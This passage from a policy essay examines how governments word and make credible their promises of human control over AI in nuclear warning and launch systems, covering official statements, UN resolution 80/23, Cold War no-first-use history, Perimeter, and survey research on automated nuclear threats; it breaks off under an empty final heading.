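The knowledge needed for a good decision is also scattered inside the government. In the United States, Green and Long explain, many secret projects belong to special access programs open only to a short list of people. Some senior Pentagon officials can see all of their department's programs but not those of the intelligence agencies, and they are usually too busy to weigh one secret against another. With AI, some of the knowledge is also held by company engineers, who may understand the model but know nothing about nuclear alert procedures. Green and Long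 recommend a single oversight committee with full-time staff. To handle AI, that staff would need someone who could judge how an attacker might use a model's error rate and someone who knew which rival was worried about that error rate.

### Admitting errors

Officials may also classify a fact because it makes them look bad. During the negotiations for the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet military resisted inspections of its factories and bases. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leaders came to suspect its motives and concluded that it was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, whose discovery might be embarrassing but would not help an enemy in a war. At about the same time, American negotiators stopped demanding inspections at any time and place because they realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms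 either. The two governments then agreed to narrower inspections. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book on arms control argues more broadly that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreement possible. The Soviet reassessment came under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had less reason than his generals to protect the old habits.

An embarrassing fact can also be dangerous to reveal. The British ministers who feared inspections in the 1930s were ashamed of their empty stores, but they also had reason to think that France would stop relying on Britain if it found out. Japan or South Korea could likewise stop relying on the United States if it admitted that a warning model often misses one type of missile. Officials should ask whether a rival or an ally would act differently after learning about the error. If the only consequence would be bad press,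 secrecy protects only the ministry.

The United States has already published error figures for a nuclear warning system. A 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater disclosed that in eighteen months the system had produced some 3,700 routine alerts, and about 150 that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. It also traced false warnings in June 1980 to a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. There is no sign that these figures helped the Soviet Union evade the sensors, because they did not show what the sensors missed. But they did make the system easier to ridicule. A state that publishes its mistakes will look more careless than a rival that publishes none, so each government has a reason to wait for the other to go first.

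Secrecy about errors can harm the state that keeps it. Holmes warns that a weapon so secret that its users never practise with it is likely to perform badly in war. Green and Long describe classified war games in which players learn nothing about a hidden capability except that it will work, which one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust". An officer who is told only that an AI model works cannot judge how far to trust its warnings. In the example above, the officer and the president's adviser on the conference call both need to know that the model misses one cruise missile in five, even if nobody outside the government should ever know.

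## Wording a promise of human control

A government can keep its warning software secret and still promise that people will stay in control of its nuclear weapons. At least seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this promise. The versions look alike, but two or three words can decide whether a promise covers the software that warns of an attack or only the final order.

### What each government has promised

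The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed joint promise in a paper for the August 2022 NPT review conference, pledging to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons. France repeated this wording on behalf of all three in October 2025, according to a transcript from the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The Trump administration has therefore endorsed wording that the Biden administration helped to write.

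The word "informing" extends the promise to work that shapes the decision, such as validating a radar track or briefing the president, and "executing" extends it to the codes, the message and the launch crew. "Critical" narrows the promise, and each government decides for itself what is critical. Software that schedules repairs to an antenna presumably is not, but a program that chooses which satellite images an analyst sees first might be. "Involvement" adds little, since an officer who watches a screen is involved without controlling anything. "Maintain" commits the three governments to continuing their present practice, which outsiders mostly do not know. Because the promise concerns nuclear use, it does not clearly apply to an AI recommendation to disperse bombers or raise the alert level, although a rival could react to either.

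In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end nuclear use. "In the loop" is stricter than "involvement" because it requires a person's approval. But the promise leaves a gap because it refers only to the president's decisions. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. If a president did the same today, the promise would not cover a commander's decision unless the delegation itself counted as the president's decision. In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the promise into an instruction that forbade national-security agencies to use AI in ways that removed the human from the actions covered by the 2022 promise.

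Congress chose different words in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. Its policy is that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, as opposed to failing to press a stop button. This is the clearest American wording on the launch itself, but it leaves out "informing", and it is a statement of policy without penalties. A stronger 2023 bill, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey and several colleagues, would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon or selected its targets without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

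When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House on this point. The statement does not mention "informing" or "executing", so it covers only the decision itself, not the steps that lead up to it or carry it out. Beijing had resisted nuclear arms talks for years, so a short sentence was probably the most Washington could get.

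China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control over "relevant weapon systems" that use AI. This promise covers weapons, whereas the Lima sentence covers a decision. The paper does not define "relevant", and China has preferred narrow definitions elsewhere. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018, it proposed classing an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started.

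Russia's December 2024 statement to the United Nations is also about weapons, and it treats human control as a constraint on weapons with AI. Russian diplomats at the Geneva talks have added that each state should choose its own forms of control. Russia has published nothing specifically about AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular situations. The table gives the most natural reading of what each text would require in four cases: an AI model reports a probable missile attack; a model ranks the strike options for a leader; a leader authorises retaliation in advance and sensors trigger it; and software steers an uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear weapon on board.

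| Text | AI reports a probable attack | AI ranks strike options | Sensors trigger retaliation authorised in advance | AI-guided vehicle carries a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper (2022) | Covered by "informing" | Covered by "informing" | Covered by "executing" | Unclear |
| US Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Covered, and an officer must approve | Covered, and an officer must approve | Covered by "executing" | Unclear |
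| US defence act for 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered by "positive human actions" | Partly covered, through the functioning of the weapon |
| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | Not covered | Not covered | Disputable | Not covered |
| China's white paper (2025) | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, if the vehicle is a "relevant" system |
| Russian statement to the UN (2024) | Not covered | Not covered | Disputable | Covered, with Russia choosing the form of control |

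AI warnings show how little the Lima sentence requires. Under the Nuclear Posture Review, an officer has to approve an AI warning before it goes any further. Under the Biden-Xi statement, software could send the alarm straight to the leader, who would have a few minutes to respond, and both governments would still have kept their word because a person made the decision. Petrov dismissed the false Soviet alarm of 1983 before anyone had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima sentence would not have required a person in his role.

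Even the broader wordings are hard to apply when a model ranks options. Suppose a model sorts 40 strike options and an officer approves the top five for the president. The officer has formally controlled the list, but the president never sees the option ranked twentieth, which might have ended the war. A government could claim to keep a human in the loop whether its officers read all 40 options or only glanced at five.

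Whether a promise of human control rules out automatic retaliation depends on when the decision to use nuclear weapons is made. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter may order retaliation, so the prime minister decides in advance, but a crew still has to conclude that Britain has been destroyed and then launch. Perimeter was broadly similar, since officers in its bunker still had to launch. Most people would accept that humans control both systems. If the officers were removed, a government could still argue that the leader had decided to use nuclear weapons on the day he switched the system on. The Biden-Xi sentence leaves room for that argument, but the American texts rule it out because they also require a person to take part in carrying out the decision.

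The word "executing" is less helpful for the AI-guided vehicle. Every ballistic missile steers itself after launch, and nobody thinks this breaks the 2022 promise, so the three governments cannot have meant every action that follows the order. But Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean, might travel for days, largely out of radio contact. Software that chose its route or final target would be doing something people used to do. A vehicle on patrol with a nuclear weapon raises another difficulty, because nobody has yet decided to use the weapon, so there is no decision to inform or execute. The Chinese and Russian wordings fit this case better, although Russia is building the vehicle.

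### The sentence that left the 2023 declaration

Washington first tried to spread its own wording. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague in February 2023, the United States published a draft Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. The draft repeated the nuclear sentence of 2022 almost word for word, but the final version, published that November, omitted it.

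Dropping the promise of human control probably made the declaration easier to sign. Most of the 50 or more states that have endorsed the text have no nuclear weapons, and some would have been uncomfortable with a sentence that took nuclear use for granted. The omission changed little in US policy, because the same promise remained in the US posture review, but the United States lost the chance to make the wording an international standard. China and Russia have not endorsed even the shorter version.

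The *Blueprint for Action* from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, repeated the sentence and added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse it. Two months later Xi agreed to the narrower sentence with Biden. China may have objected to any of the blueprint's many other clauses, so the contrast proves little, but it fits the view that Beijing will discuss the decision to use nuclear weapons but avoids discussing the systems around it. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed the declaration, and this time neither the United States nor China did.

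### Resolution 80/23

Non-nuclear states then tried to write the promise themselves. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, and told the disarmament committee that the resolution would require no new budget or body, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December.

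UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report on those policies voluntarily where security allows. On a strict reading, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the P5, so the request to publish does not cover the other four nuclear-armed states, though the demand for human control applies to all states.

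The text clearly covers the warning and ranking cases, because both happen inside the command system. It also covers automatic retaliation, unless a government argues that switching the system on was enough oversight. Whether it covers the AI-guided vehicle is again doubtful, because a torpedo is not obviously part of a command system. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this one can only request that states comply.

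It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

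The explanations show that few of them objected to the principle. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, told the committee that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the three countries' own promise of human control. India said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it added that AI might improve command systems, that states did not yet share an understanding of the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Pakistan also affirmed that only humans should decide, but found the resolution too narrow, because decision-support tools and autonomous weapons outside the command system can cause escalation as well. It also complained that the resolution ignored differences in how much each state publishes about its systems.

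China said that several paragraphs overemphasized the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command without addressing the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. According to the Singapore institute RSIS, Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

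RSIS infers that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible for China and Russia, whose explanations were about who may discuss the subject and how much. The American position came from a broader objection to UN governance of AI. The United States also voted against a second resolution, on military AI in general, after supporting a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American complaint that the measure risked creating "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, add that the American delegation called UN attempts to determine the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty.

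The resolution also asked for more than any of the nuclear powers had promised. The 2022 wording concerns "critical" actions, whereas the Assembly demanded control and oversight of entire systems. A navy that uses software to detect jamming and reroute messages within a second cannot have an officer approve each change. It could say that an officer supervises the software, and "oversight" may be broad enough to cover that, but a cautious legal adviser would hesitate to accept the demand. The three Western governments did not make this argument in public. It would have been stronger than their objection that the resolution did not praise AI's benefits, because the preamble partly does so by noting that AI might help to verify disarmament.

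Some supporters also criticised the text. Switzerland voted for it but thought it did not address the issues specific to human control of nuclear weapons and mixed the general weaknesses of digital systems with those of AI. Switzerland abstained in a separate committee vote on a paragraph about malfunctions, intrusions and AI "hallucinations", which passed by 94 to 8 with 47 abstentions. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to try to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back". Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks and opportunities.

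Mexico's concessions therefore won no votes from nuclear-armed states. Mexico did gain a place for the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026, so no one will have to argue for including it. Under the resolution on military AI in general, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to exchange views, with no mandate to agree on nuclear wording. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian research institute ORF, calls the December resolution a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

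### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT was the obvious place to agree on a common text, since the P5 and most of the states that supported Mexico belong to it. Its review conference opened in New York in late April 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), an important reason was that the American delegation insisted on a sentence naming Iran as a country that could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it.

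The language on AI had dropped out of the drafts by then, and it is unclear which delegation wanted it removed. Flatoff and Kimball write that the P5, despite their quarrels, worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments on nuclear weapons from successive drafts, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. Russia objected to other paragraphs, and two of them were removed in the final round. Because delegates were looking for things to cut, a sentence on AI could have been cut without determined opposition.

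The failure also deprived the NPT's members of a procedure that might have mattered more than another sentence about human control. Under the final draft, the nuclear-weapon states would have presented their national reports at the next review conference and discussed them in person with the other members. Diplomats could then have asked which actions a government counts as critical. The next conference is not due until 2031.

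### The Trump-Xi understanding

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they and Putin also issued the declaration against nuclear war. The next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence, the administration's name for AI] makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

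The first promise applies to any military decision and assumes that AI makes some of them, while the last applies only to the launch of major operations. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike is a major military action.

No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account closest to it came from the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both versions. Xi's words are about AI in general and describe a goal for the two countries.

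Bessent's account settles the four cases no better than the Lima sentence does. AI could report an attack or rank the options as long as a person was "involved" in the result. A leader who had authorised retaliation in advance would arguably have been involved too. An AI-guided vehicle would be allowed if somebody had ordered its launch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

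The understanding extends to conventional war, which could be an advance because the Lima sentence does not cover the danger that worries Ford most, a conventional attack that looks like a nuclear one. But a drone strike on a single command post may not count as a "major" operation, even if that post also serves nuclear forces. It is also unclear whether the new understanding adds to the Lima sentence or replaces it. An American official who wanted to rely on a Chinese promise would do better to cite the 2024 text, which both governments published. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which officials could use to ask what the November wording means.

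### Whether the promises are too easy

Ford and other critics think that the Lima sentence required neither government to give anything up. It also does not address the more likely danger that a human will act on a false warning or a slanted briefing. Worse, it may create false comfort, because a legislator who hears that humans control nuclear weapons might stop asking what those humans see on their screens.

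Defenders have two good replies. The first is that a promise that requires no change today can constrain a government later. As missiles get faster and software improves, a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may start to find automatic retaliation attractive. Officers and legislators who opposed the idea could then quote their own president's words. The second is that China agreed to the sentence because it was narrow. Asking for "informing and executing" would have meant discussing Chinese command systems, and China's abstention in 2025 shows how unwelcome that subject is.

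The first reply depends on how seriously a government takes its earlier words. The 2022 wording has held up fairly well, surviving a change of American president and a general American retreat from UN texts on AI. There is no such evidence yet for the Lima sentence. Bessent's version two years later was looser, a small sign that neither side has treated the original as a text to build on.

A promise can also be too broad. India's point about useful AI is the stronger argument for this, because a rule that an officer must approve every step could exclude software that catches errors an exhausted officer would miss. A weaker argument is that a strict ban on automatic retaliation might push a vulnerable state towards launching on warning, if the Soviet officer Yarynich was right that Perimeter made it easier for leaders to wait. Perimeter kept a crew in the bunker, so it gave leaders this reassurance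 without full automation.

An official who wanted a better text could stop looking for one phrase and write a sentence for each case:

- An officer will compare every AI warning of a missile attack with an independent sensor before it reaches the leader.
- Officers will show the leader which strike options software has ranked low or removed.
- No nuclear weapon will be launched in retaliation unless a person decides, after the attack, to launch it.
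- No uncrewed vehicle other than a missile will carry a nuclear weapon.

The United States could accept the sentence on warnings fairly easily, since it already requires two kinds of sensor. A state with few satellites or radars might have to admit that it has no second source. The sentence on options would cost little money, but outsiders could hardly check whether a state kept to it. Britain could accept the sentence on retaliation if a submarine commander's conclusion that the government is gone counts as a decision, and Russia could make the same argument about the crew in the Perimeter bunker. Russia could not accept the sentence on vehicles without giving up Poseidon. Outsiders could learn more from that refusal than from a refusal to sign a vague sentence about human control, which can mean almost anything.

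Specific sentences reveal to a rival which checks it would have to defeat, and they force a government that later changes its procedures to withdraw a promise publicly. This is probably why governments prefer "critical" and "relevant". They could compromise by publishing the sentence on retaliation, which reveals little, and discussing the others privately.

### Whether the promises legitimise nuclear use

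Many supporters of disarmament worry that a promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons assumes that someone may properly use them. The three Western powers called their 2022 paper *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, but to a government that considers the weapons illegitimate, no way of keeping them is "responsible". In the 2025 committee debates, New Zealand and Ireland made a similar complaint about Japan's annual disarmament resolution, fearing that condemning "irresponsible" nuclear rhetoric implied that some nuclear rhetoric was responsible.

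Mexico tried to draft the resolution in a way that answered the objection that promising human control would legitimize nuclear weapons. The demand for human control applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble states that reducing risks does not replace disarmament. Zimbabwe told the committee that it had voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use". Iran, Egypt and New Zealand also voted yes, so the objection did not stop some of the firmest critics of the nuclear powers from supporting the resolution.

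A promise of human control over AI seems unlikely to make a president more willing to use a nuclear weapon. The more realistic danger is that the nuclear powers will offer such promises instead of arms reductions. There is some evidence of this from the 2026 conference, where the P5 cut specific disarmament commitments from the drafts while each could point to its own statements about human control. But removing the statements would not have restored the commitments. A non-nuclear state loses little by asking for both, as long as it does not accept a promise about AI in place of other commitments.

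## Making the promise believable

A government that has settled the wording of a promise still has to convince its rivals. The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1982 with a larger promise than keeping nuclear weapons under human control. On 15 June, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the United Nations General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev pledging that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons.

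### The Soviet pledge of 1982

Brezhnev (1982), in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, argued that any nuclear war could destroy civilisation, and that if the other nuclear powers made the same promise, they would in effect have banned nuclear use. He did not tie the pledge to any change in Soviet forces. He also kept some flexibility by adding that Moscow would take into account how the other nuclear powers behaved.

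Western governments gave the pledge little weight. The Michigan Daily (1982) reported that President Reagan had said at a news conference the month before that such a declaration served no useful purpose. One reason was NATO's own doctrine. In April, Secretary of State Alexander Haig had explained that NATO would meet an attack at whatever level it came and keep the option of escalating (*Address by Secretary of State Haig*). The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its East European satellites, had more tanks in Europe, so a war without nuclear weapons would have favoured Moscow, and even a sincere pledge could have been unwelcome. The pledge was also easy to dismiss as propaganda because West Europeans were then protesting against the new American missiles.

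American intelligence was still sceptical four years later. According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), Soviet doctrine had a strong bias towards massive pre-emption, meaning a first strike made because the enemy seems about to attack. Warsaw Pact planners thought they could win a European war with conventional forces alone. But they expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons as their armies reached the Rhine, and they doubted that they could detect its preparations in time. A successful advance would therefore have given them more reason to fire first. A Soviet leader could have made the 1982 pledge sincerely and still broken it, convinced that NATO was about to launch.

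After German reunification in 1990, the German Defence Ministry studied some 25,000 surviving East German army documents, and the Cold War International History Project (1992) published the ministry's report in English. In a 1983 exercise, Warsaw Pact staffs planned to reach the French frontier in 13 to 15 days and the Spanish border by day 35. In a 1980 exercise, the Soviet and East German forces leading the attack had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons: 205 longer-range missiles, 380 short-range missiles and 255 bombs. The planners blamed NATO for starting the war but usually skipped the defensive phase that would have followed a NATO attack. In some exercises, the Pact struck first with nuclear weapons, by surprise.

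These files do not prove that the pledge was a lie. Most of the detailed nuclear plans date from before June 1982, and for some time after 1981 the exercise documents contain no operational plans for nuclear use. They reappear in 1988. The pledge may have changed the training. In July 1982 Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* that it would require the armed forces to pay more attention to keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear. But the gap may also reflect missing records, because the Pact routinely destroyed exercise papers and the 1983 set is the only one from its series to survive complete. East German officers also learned nothing about real Soviet nuclear plans beyond what the exercises showed.

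Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, later denied that Moscow had ever intended to use nuclear weapons first, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. He was interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Akhromeev had a reputation to protect, but he may have been honest, because an officer who sees pre-emption as a response to an attack already under way would not call it first use. The archives do not settle whether Soviet leaders were sincere, but they show that the army had the weapons and training to break the pledge, which was enough to justify Western doubts.

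The Warsaw Pact also doubted NATO's defensive intentions, even when it had the alliance's secret war plans. East German spies obtained the plans, which were essentially defensive, but East German and Soviet leaders took them for the cover for a first strike, according to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*. The East German army's operations staff also altered the figures, adding imaginary West German corps and 17 French divisions until NATO appeared to outnumber the Pact by six to one on the way to Berlin. The intelligence officers' count was far lower, and their accurate list of the signs of a NATO attack carried a note forbidding readers to quote it. A state may therefore convince a rival's intelligence service without convincing the officers who plan the war.

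### What makes a pledge credible

The United States has repeatedly considered making its own no-first-use pledge. Congress requested a study of the idea in its defence act for fiscal year 2020, and Chambers, Milne and colleagues carried it out in *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) examined how rivals received the pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. They found that a rival believes such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the pledging state's military cannot use nuclear weapons first against it. Both conditions are rare, and a state needs a pledge most when relations are bad.

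Their theory rests on costly signals. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a state. Storing its warheads away from its missiles might cost 4 to a state that plans only to retaliate, mainly because the weapons become more vulnerable. It might cost 30 to a state that plans a surprise attack, because trucks carrying the warheads back would warn the target. Only the state that plans only to retaliate gains by taking the step, so a rival that observes it has reason to believe the promise.

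How much a rival learns from a step depends on how much more likely an honest state is to take it than a dishonest one. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state is honest. If honest and dishonest states are equally willing to make a verbal pledge, hearing one leaves that estimate at 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of honest states would store their warheads and only 10 per cent of dishonest ones would, seeing the state do so raises the estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent.

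A country's forces are the most visible evidence of whether it means its pledge, but almost any weapon that can retaliate can also strike first. Analysts therefore look at details such as where the weapons are, how quickly crews could fire them, and whether they are accurate enough to destroy an enemy's silos. Short-range missiles close to a border fit a no-first-use pledge badly, because an advancing enemy would soon overrun them. Foreign analysts long believed that China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, which made its pledge somewhat more plausible. Its new silos and its claims of rapid response have weakened that argument. Alberque (2025), writing for the Pacific Forum, doubts that the no-first-use treaty China has proposed to the P5 is what it appears to be, and notes that it would leave out the nuclear states outside the NPT.

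Exercises are harder to disguise over many years. An army that never rehearses using nuclear weapons first will do it badly, so a state that secretly plans to do so must either practise and risk being seen, or accept the loss of skill. NATO's exercises were consistent with its doctrine, which allowed first use. According to the CIA, NATO was the first to use nuclear weapons in every exercise the Soviets analysed from the mid-1960s onwards, and Soviet planners expected it to do the same in a war.

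A domestic law forbidding automated launch gives contractors grounds to refuse orders for such a system and legislators grounds to ask about it. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, considers executive orders inadequate because the next government can change them. Laws are less reassuring where no court or parliament can act against the leader, and even in the United States no statute would physically prevent a president from ordering first use.

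In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished signals that burden a state at once, such as moving its warheads, from signals that hurt it only if it breaks its word. How much breaking its word hurts depends partly on how clear the state was. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that Americans punish a leader who abandons an explicit nuclear threat but not one who abandons a vague one (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). For the same reason, breaking a vague promise probably hurts a state less than breaking a clear one.

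However, the embarrassment of breaking a promise is small compared with everything else at stake in nuclear use, and it would hardly restrain a leader who had decided that nuclear war was unavoidable. The promise has more effect in peacetime, when breaking it means asking officers to train for something the government has publicly ruled out.

### Perimeter and the value of being known

Some states have the opposite problem and want a rival to believe that they would retaliate even if nobody in the capital survived to give the order. The Soviet Union built a system for such retaliation but kept it secret.

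The Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, let a bunker crew retaliate if it lost contact with the leadership during a nuclear attack. Commanders could switch it on in a crisis, and it then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect an explosion. To retaliate, the crew would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would fly across the country broadcasting the launch order to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket transmitted the order in flight and an intercontinental missile launched in response.

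Perimeter countered the American strategy of targeting the Soviet leadership and its command posts, which President Carter had given more weight in a 1980 directive. An American planner who hoped that killing the leaders would prevent a Soviet missile launch might have abandoned that idea on learning about Perimeter. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not discourage the attack it was meant to survive. The American scholar Bruce Blair made it widely known in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

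Moscow's reasons for keeping Perimeter secret have to be inferred. Publicity would have encouraged the United States to look for the bunkers and to jam the command rockets' radios. It would also have been an admission that Soviet leaders expected to die in the first minutes of a war. If Yarynich was right that Perimeter was partly meant to calm the leaders themselves, the enemy did not need to know about it for that purpose. But secrecy may have made Moscow's 1982 no-first-use pledge harder to believe. A state that is sure of retaliating has less reason to pre-empt, so evidence of Perimeter would have supported the pledge better than anything Brezhnev said. Moscow could have announced that the system existed while hiding the locations and the trigger, as the Russian missile commander did in 2011.

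### North Korea's clause on automatic retaliation

North Korea made its threat public in a law of September 2022. The law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately," under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system over the country's nuclear forces. The clause is most plausibly a response to South Korean plans, which include strikes on the North's leadership. It is meant to convince anyone considering killing Kim Jong Un that the missiles would be launched anyway.

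"Automatically" could mean that a computer launches, or that officers have standing orders to launch without waiting for Kim. Either would be out of character for Kim, who keeps nuclear decisions to himself. A dictator who worries about a coup has good reason not to give a general or a machine the means to start a nuclear war. North Korea also has few sensors to tell a decapitation strike from a power failure. State media have since reported drills with a command system called the "nuclear trigger", but have not explained what would set it off. North Korea may have announced automatic launch without having the equipment for it, whereas the Soviet Union had the equipment but did not announce it.

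The clause is dangerous even if it is only partly true. In a conventional war, American and South Korean aircraft would probably attack radars, radio masts and command posts early, and North Korean officers might decide that their nuclear command system was in danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that a government that exaggerates a nuclear threat may weaken its own resolve or grow used to warnings, while one that dismisses a threat as a bluff without careful study may end up in a catastrophe.

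### Testing whether an automated threat works

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people believe a nuclear threat more when a machine would carry it out. They argue that a threat to fire on a country that can hit back is hard to believe because the leader has strong reasons not to follow through, whereas a program would not weigh the consequences. A leader who hands the decision to a program can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

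They asked British respondents to imagine that in 2030 Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if the warning system detects the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked with missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether Britain should make such an attack.

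| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Putin's line | Fear of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023; each saw one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024; each saw one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but the difference was not statistically significant | Higher with automation |
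| 117 MPs, October 2024; each saw both versions in random order | About 39% in both versions | Support for crossing it about 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

The first version of the wording included the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement because a real system might have an override.

The MPs' answers are the most interesting because MPs have more say than the public over whether Britain fights. They did not think the automated threat was more likely to end in nuclear use, but they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. The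 nine-point difference also amounts to only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This is true of the first public sample but overstates the results for the MPs.

Their earlier paper also compared both threats with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. MPs put the chance at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Most of the effect on belief came from making the threat explicit, and for MPs automation added almost nothing. A leader could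 therefore get much of the advantage without giving up control.

The survey's design favours automation in one respect, because it told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, and no government could be so sure in a real crisis. The survey also covers only one country, one aggressor and one scenario, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers.

### Bluffing about automation

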